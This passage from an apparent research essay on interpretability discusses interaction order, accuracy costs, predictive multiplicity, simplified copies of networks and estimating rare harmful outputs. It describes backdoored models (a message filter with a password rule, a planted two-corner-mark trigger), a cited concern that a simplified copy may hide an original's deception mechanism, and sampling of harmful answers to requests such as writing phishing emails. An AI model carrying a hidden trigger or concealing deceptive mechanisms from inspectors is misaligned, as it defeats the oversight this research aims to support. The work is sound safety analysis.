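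In this example, we can also combine the checks exactly. Each value feeds into just one multiplication, so the two inputs of any multiplication come from different bits and can vary independently. We can therefore compute the possible outputs of the first layer, use them as the possible inputs of the second, and continue to the last layer without considering any impossible combination.

Bounding each value separately stops working when a network uses a value more than once. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, and let one layer compute h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 − x. The next layer outputs ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which is always 0. But if we know only that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, we have to allow for both being 1, which would give an output of 1. Ordinary networks reuse nearly every value, so such false alarms can build up from layer to layer. Tracking how the values depend on one another avoids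 them but requires much more computation.

Researchers have developed methods to calculate such bounds for neural networks. According to Wei and colleagues, researchers had mostly tested these methods on small changes around particular inputs. A claim about all of a model's behaviour requires bounds over every possible input.

The layer-by-layer count also needs more than a low order at each layer, since every efficient computation can meet that condition. But it covers the whole computation, which makes it the most suitable of the four counts for a claim about everything a model might do, even though the last premise is hardest to establish for it. Learned features can still help by showing where to look and naming some of the intermediate values.

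### How software testers fix their units

Software engineers face a similar problem when a program has too many settings to test in every combination. In t-way combinatorial testing, they choose tests so that every combination of values of any t settings appears at least once. For three settings that are on or off, written as 1 or 0, the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover all four combinations of any two settings. Testing everything would take eight tests, and the saving is much larger for programs with many settings. But these four tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three settings are on.

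A claim to have covered all pairs depends on how the tester defines the parameters. Suppose a program has three settings with two values each. Four tests can cover all pairs. If the tester merges the first two settings into one parameter with four values, only one pair of parameters remains, but it has eight combinations, so covering all pairs now takes eight tests, even though the program has not changed. Testers therefore have to fix the parameters and their possible values before they can say what they have covered.

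Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) applied the idea behind this method to machine learning. They looked for the smallest set of input columns that determined a model's prediction, using three tabular datasets and three types of model. Most predictions depended on only a subset of the columns. This is encouraging for tests that cover small combinations, but a set of columns can determine a prediction without interacting. One of the three models was logistic regression, which adds up the contributions of its inputs before converting the total into a probability. The result also allows for exceptions, which are the main concern of enumerative safety.

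The columns of a table are fixed before anyone trains a model. With learned features, a tester would have to train an autoencoder and freeze its feature list before counting combinations, and the result would apply only to that list. For one of the GPT-2 autoencoders with 16,384 features, a tester might cover all 134 million pairs. But if 75% of the features reappear in a second training run, about 44% of those pairs contain at least one feature that has no close match in the new list.

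## What a small accuracy cost shows

Checking every term of a model is easier if its designers limited its interaction order from the start. The accuracy lost to this limit, called the accuracy cost, depends on both the order allowed and the representation used to define that order.

### Two parts of the cost

Let A be the best accuracy that any model can reach from the raw input, and A(R) the best that any model can reach from the units of a representation R. Let A(R, k) be the best accuracy of a model that has order at most k in those units. The accuracy cost is then

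A − A(R, k) = [A − A(R)] + [A(R) − A(R, k)].

The first bracket is the representation cost, the accuracy lost because the units leave out part of the input. The second is the order cost, the accuracy lost because no term may combine more than k units. Suppose a network classifies 90% of images correctly from pixels and 85% from a list of concept scores, while an additive head on the same scores reaches 84%. The total cost is 6 points, but comparing only the two models that use concept scores would show a cost of 1 point.

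Nobody knows the best possible accuracies, so researchers estimate the accuracy cost by comparing trained models, and the estimate can be negative. When Koh and colleagues graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, their concept model had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for the unrestricted network.

Patches that together cover the whole image contain every pixel, so their representation cost is zero. If VGG-16 stands in for the best unrestricted model, the 2.5-point gap between it and the largest-patch BagNet is therefore all order cost, except that part of it may come from the BagNet's use of the same function at every position. If we describe each patch by its 2,048 features instead of its pixels, the features may have lost some detail, so the gap could include both representation and order cost. We could separate the two by freezing the features and training a head that can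 combine patches freely. Brendel and Bethge compared whole networks, so they measured the total.

Radenovic and colleagues gave all their heads the same concept scores, so they measured only the accuracy lost by limiting interaction order. That loss was zero on CUB and 3.6 points on iNaturalist. They did not train a network on the photographs themselves, so the accuracy lost by using concepts instead of photographs is unknown. Koh and colleagues did train such a network to compare with their 112 bird concepts, but they used only a linear head on the concepts, so their figure again combines both losses.

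### Why the encoder matters

Koh and colleagues' bird models show how much the drop in accuracy depends on the encoder. Training the encoder and the head together instead of separately cut the total drop from 6.5 points to 2.4, although the concept names were the same and the head was linear both times. Joint training let the encoder adjust its concept scores to suit the task.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) studied such adjustments in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. In one test, the answer was the OR of two yes-or-no concepts. When training put little weight on concept accuracy, the score for the first concept alone strongly predicted both the second concept and the answer. The encoder had already combined the two concepts, so the head had little left to compute. Parisini and colleagues list a head of the wrong form among the main causes of leakage, so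 limiting the head's order can itself move interactions into the encoder. In the extreme case, the encoder outputs the answer itself, and limiting the head does not reduce accuracy.

We therefore cannot rank accuracy losses in different representations by size alone. For the parity of 100 bits, a first-order model loses no accuracy whether its unit is the number of 1s or the parity itself, even though the encoder only sums the bits in the first case and does the whole task in the second.

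A fair ranking would need a measure of encoder complexity, and researchers have not agreed on one. They faced the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to work out the property itself, even if the network makes no use of it. Sutter and colleagues list several attempted remedies, including controls for how much a probe can memorise, comparisons of its accuracy with its complexity, and probes trained to have short descriptions. They say the debate was never resolved. We can still safely rank one representation above another if it loses less accuracy and its encoder is simpler by every plausible measure.

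### Replacing a model and explaining it

If a first-order model is accurate enough, people can deploy it in place of the original. They know its order from its design, and anything they learn by checking its terms applies to the system they are using. A hospital that adopts a patch-additive X-ray classifier does not need to know how an unrestricted network would have reached its diagnoses.

A restricted model can do almost as well as the original even when the original is not nearly first-order. Suppose a message filter adds up a danger score for each word, but lets through any message containing a certain five-word password. An additive copy without the password rule gives the same result on all other messages. If ten messages in a million contain the password, the two filters agree on at least 99.999% of messages. The copy is the better one to deploy because it has no back door, but as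 an explanation of the original it omits the password rule, which an inspector most needs to know about.

Similar accuracy is weaker evidence than agreement. Two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ can disagree on any share of inputs from |e₁ − e₂| to e₁ + e₂ (or 100%, if that sum is larger). Disagreement is lowest when one model repeats all of the other's mistakes, and it reaches e₁ + e₂ when they never err on the same input. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bird model was wrong on 19.9% of photographs and the unrestricted network on 17.5%. With these error rates, the two could disagree on between 2.4% and 37.4% of the photographs.

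The knee X-ray models are a real example. When Koh and colleagues replaced the nonlinear head with a linear one, the grades stayed about as accurate, so the order cost was close to zero. They then corrected some of the concept scores using radiologists' assessments. This improved the grades less with the linear head than with the nonlinear one, so the two heads were computing different functions of the same ten concepts. They could not explain the difference.

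### Equally accurate models that disagree

Researchers call such conflicts between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity, and a set of equally good models a Rashomon set. Models can conflict even when they share the same data and design. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that two models trained on the same dataset can disagree frequently if training involves randomness and can reach different solutions.

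Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In their main experiments, all but two of the networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the networks in a group did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one group trained on blood cells to 50% for one trained on breast ultrasound scans.

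An image counts towards these figures if even one network disagrees with the others, so two networks picked at random would disagree less often. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as they are wrong, provided that their combined confidence matches their accuracy. By that rule, two networks that are each 89% accurate would disagree on about 11% of images. The test for equal accuracy was also weak for some groups of networks. In one group trained on breast scans, accuracy varied by up to 16 points, but the test did not detect a difference. On a dataset like that, a drop in accuracy of a few points could be due to chance.

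A small change in average accuracy can also hide larger changes for individual images. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to a larger network for X-rays, average accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, but agreement within the group changed for 13.4% of the images.

Even models known to be first-order can differ in what they learn. Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 copies of an additive model of California house prices, changing only the random seed. The copies' curves for each input differed most where data were sparse. The average spread was 0.99 when each input had its own network, but only 0.20 when the inputs shared basis curves. The data had not fully determined what each input contributes, especially for unusual houses.

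Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, reduce such disagreement by correcting models that conflict around a given example. Their corrections worked on several datasets while keeping accuracy competitive. They also suggest training a single interpretable model on the reconciled predictions. This is useful for someone who wants a dependable replacement, but the new model does not show how any of the earlier ones worked.

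### Copies of a particular network

A better way to explain a particular network is to build a simpler copy of it and count how often the two give the same answer. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that had learned to match nested brackets. In one attention layer, they kept only four dimensions of the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the network attends to. On familiar bracket patterns, the copy made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the copy often differed from it.

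Another simplified copy erred in the opposite direction. It slightly outperformed the original network on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handled them. Friedman and colleagues did not limit interaction order, but a low-order copy could err in the same ways.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this concern to safety. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in a simplified copy, the original may still have one, because two networks can produce the same output in different ways.

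The quality of a copy also depends on whether one compares outputs or internal activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests two ways of simplifying Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model. One uses transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer with only a few features active at a time. The other keeps some of the layer's own neurons and adds a trained linear correction. The version with the original neurons came closer to the full model's predictions but reproduced the layer's activations less accurately. Interaction order in pixels or words depends only on the function the network computes, so a copy used to study it needs to match only the outputs. A copy used to study order in learned features also has to match the internal activations.

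### Average accuracy and rare behaviour

If accuracy drops by 0.1 percentage points on a million inputs, the restricted model makes 1,000 more errors overall. It might, for example, make 5,000 new errors and correct 4,000 old ones. A harmful behaviour that occurs on ten of the million inputs can change accuracy by at most 0.001 points, a hundredth of that drop.

Real test sets are usually much smaller. A random sample of 50,000 inputs has about a 61% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs ten times in a million inputs. Chance alone would also typically shift the measured accuracy of a 90% accurate model by about 0.13 points, which is more than the entire accuracy loss in this example.

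A concept model that is less accurate than an unrestricted network on one test set can be more accurate on another, because accuracy is an average over particular test data. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared against its own type of scene, such as a forest path, during training. They then shuffled the scenes for the test. The jointly trained concept model classified 51.8% of these birds correctly, 14.5 points more than the unrestricted network's 37.3%, although it had been 2.4 points less accurate on ordinary photographs. The unrestricted network had relied more on the backgrounds, which a test with the same pairings of birds and scenes would not have revealed.

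### Testing for rare behaviour directly

Developers can test for rare behaviour directly instead of relying on average accuracy. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave language models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email to obtain bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

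Sampling so many answers is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. With n sampled answers y, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/n) Σ h(y) p(y)/q(y), summed over the samples,

where h(y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(y) and q(y) are its probabilities under the original and the unsafe model. Suppose each harmful answer is 1,000 times likelier under the unsafe model, and 50 of 500 samples are harmful. Each of the 50 then counts as 0.001, which gives an estimate of 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

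Their method estimates how often a known request leads to a harmful answer, so it may miss dangers in inputs that nobody has tried. Even harmless rewordings of a request changed the estimated risk by orders of magnitude, but the estimates could still be used to predict average and worst-case risk on new requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, likewise predicted risks for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

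*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often small transformers would give a particular token the highest score, where the true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that triggered this result often found none and wrongly estimated the probability as zero. Methods that modelled the network's activations avoided these zeros but gave biased estimates.

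Without such methods, it takes about 3/p random tests with no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. That is 300,000 tests for a rate of ten in a million, and 3 billion for one in a billion. The result holds only for the distribution the test inputs came from, so it offers little protection against an attacker who knows the password.

Someone also has to decide which behaviour to look for. Angell and colleagues needed a judge to recognise harmful answers, and Parulekar and Liu had to specify a token. Direct tests are the best way to measure a known risk, but enumerative safety appealed partly because it might reveal dangers nobody had thought to test for.

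### A more informative experiment

To find out where a small accuracy cost comes from, one can fix the encoder and vary the order, then fix the order and vary the encoder. Radenovic and colleagues did the first with their bird concepts. Brendel and Bethge did the second when they compared three patch sizes at order one. But the two studies used different images and encoders, so their results cannot be combined. A single experiment could cover both:

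1. Train an unrestricted network, which serves as the original, and retrain it several times from different random starts.
2. Choose several encoders, such as patches of three sizes, a list of named concepts and the features of a sparse autoencoder. Freeze each encoder before training any heads, so that a limit on the head cannot push interactions into the encoder.
3. For each encoder, train heads of order one, two and three and an unrestricted head. Train one set on the correct answers and another to reproduce the original's outputs.
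4. For every combination, report the accuracy, the agreement with the original, the number of parameters in the encoder, and the number of pixels on which one unit can depend.

For a given encoder, the accuracy gap between the original and the unrestricted head estimates how much accuracy is lost to the representation. The gap between the unrestricted and low-order heads estimates how much is lost by limiting the interaction order. If the accuracy loss at order one shrinks only as the encoder grows, the encoder is probably combining the inputs.

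The heads trained on correct answers would show how well a restricted model can replace the original network, while those trained on the original's outputs would show how well such a model can explain it. The retrained networks provide a baseline for judging the explanation. If they disagree with the original on 10% of images and an additive copy does too, the copy has captured nothing specific to that network.

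The researchers could also plant a rare behaviour by training the original to misclassify any photograph with small marks in two opposite corners, but not photographs with only one mark. A copy that is additive in small patches could not reproduce this rule in its class scores, because no patch contains both marks. Its accuracy and its agreement with the original on ordinary photographs could still be high, and the experiment would show how high they can be when a copy misses a known behaviour.
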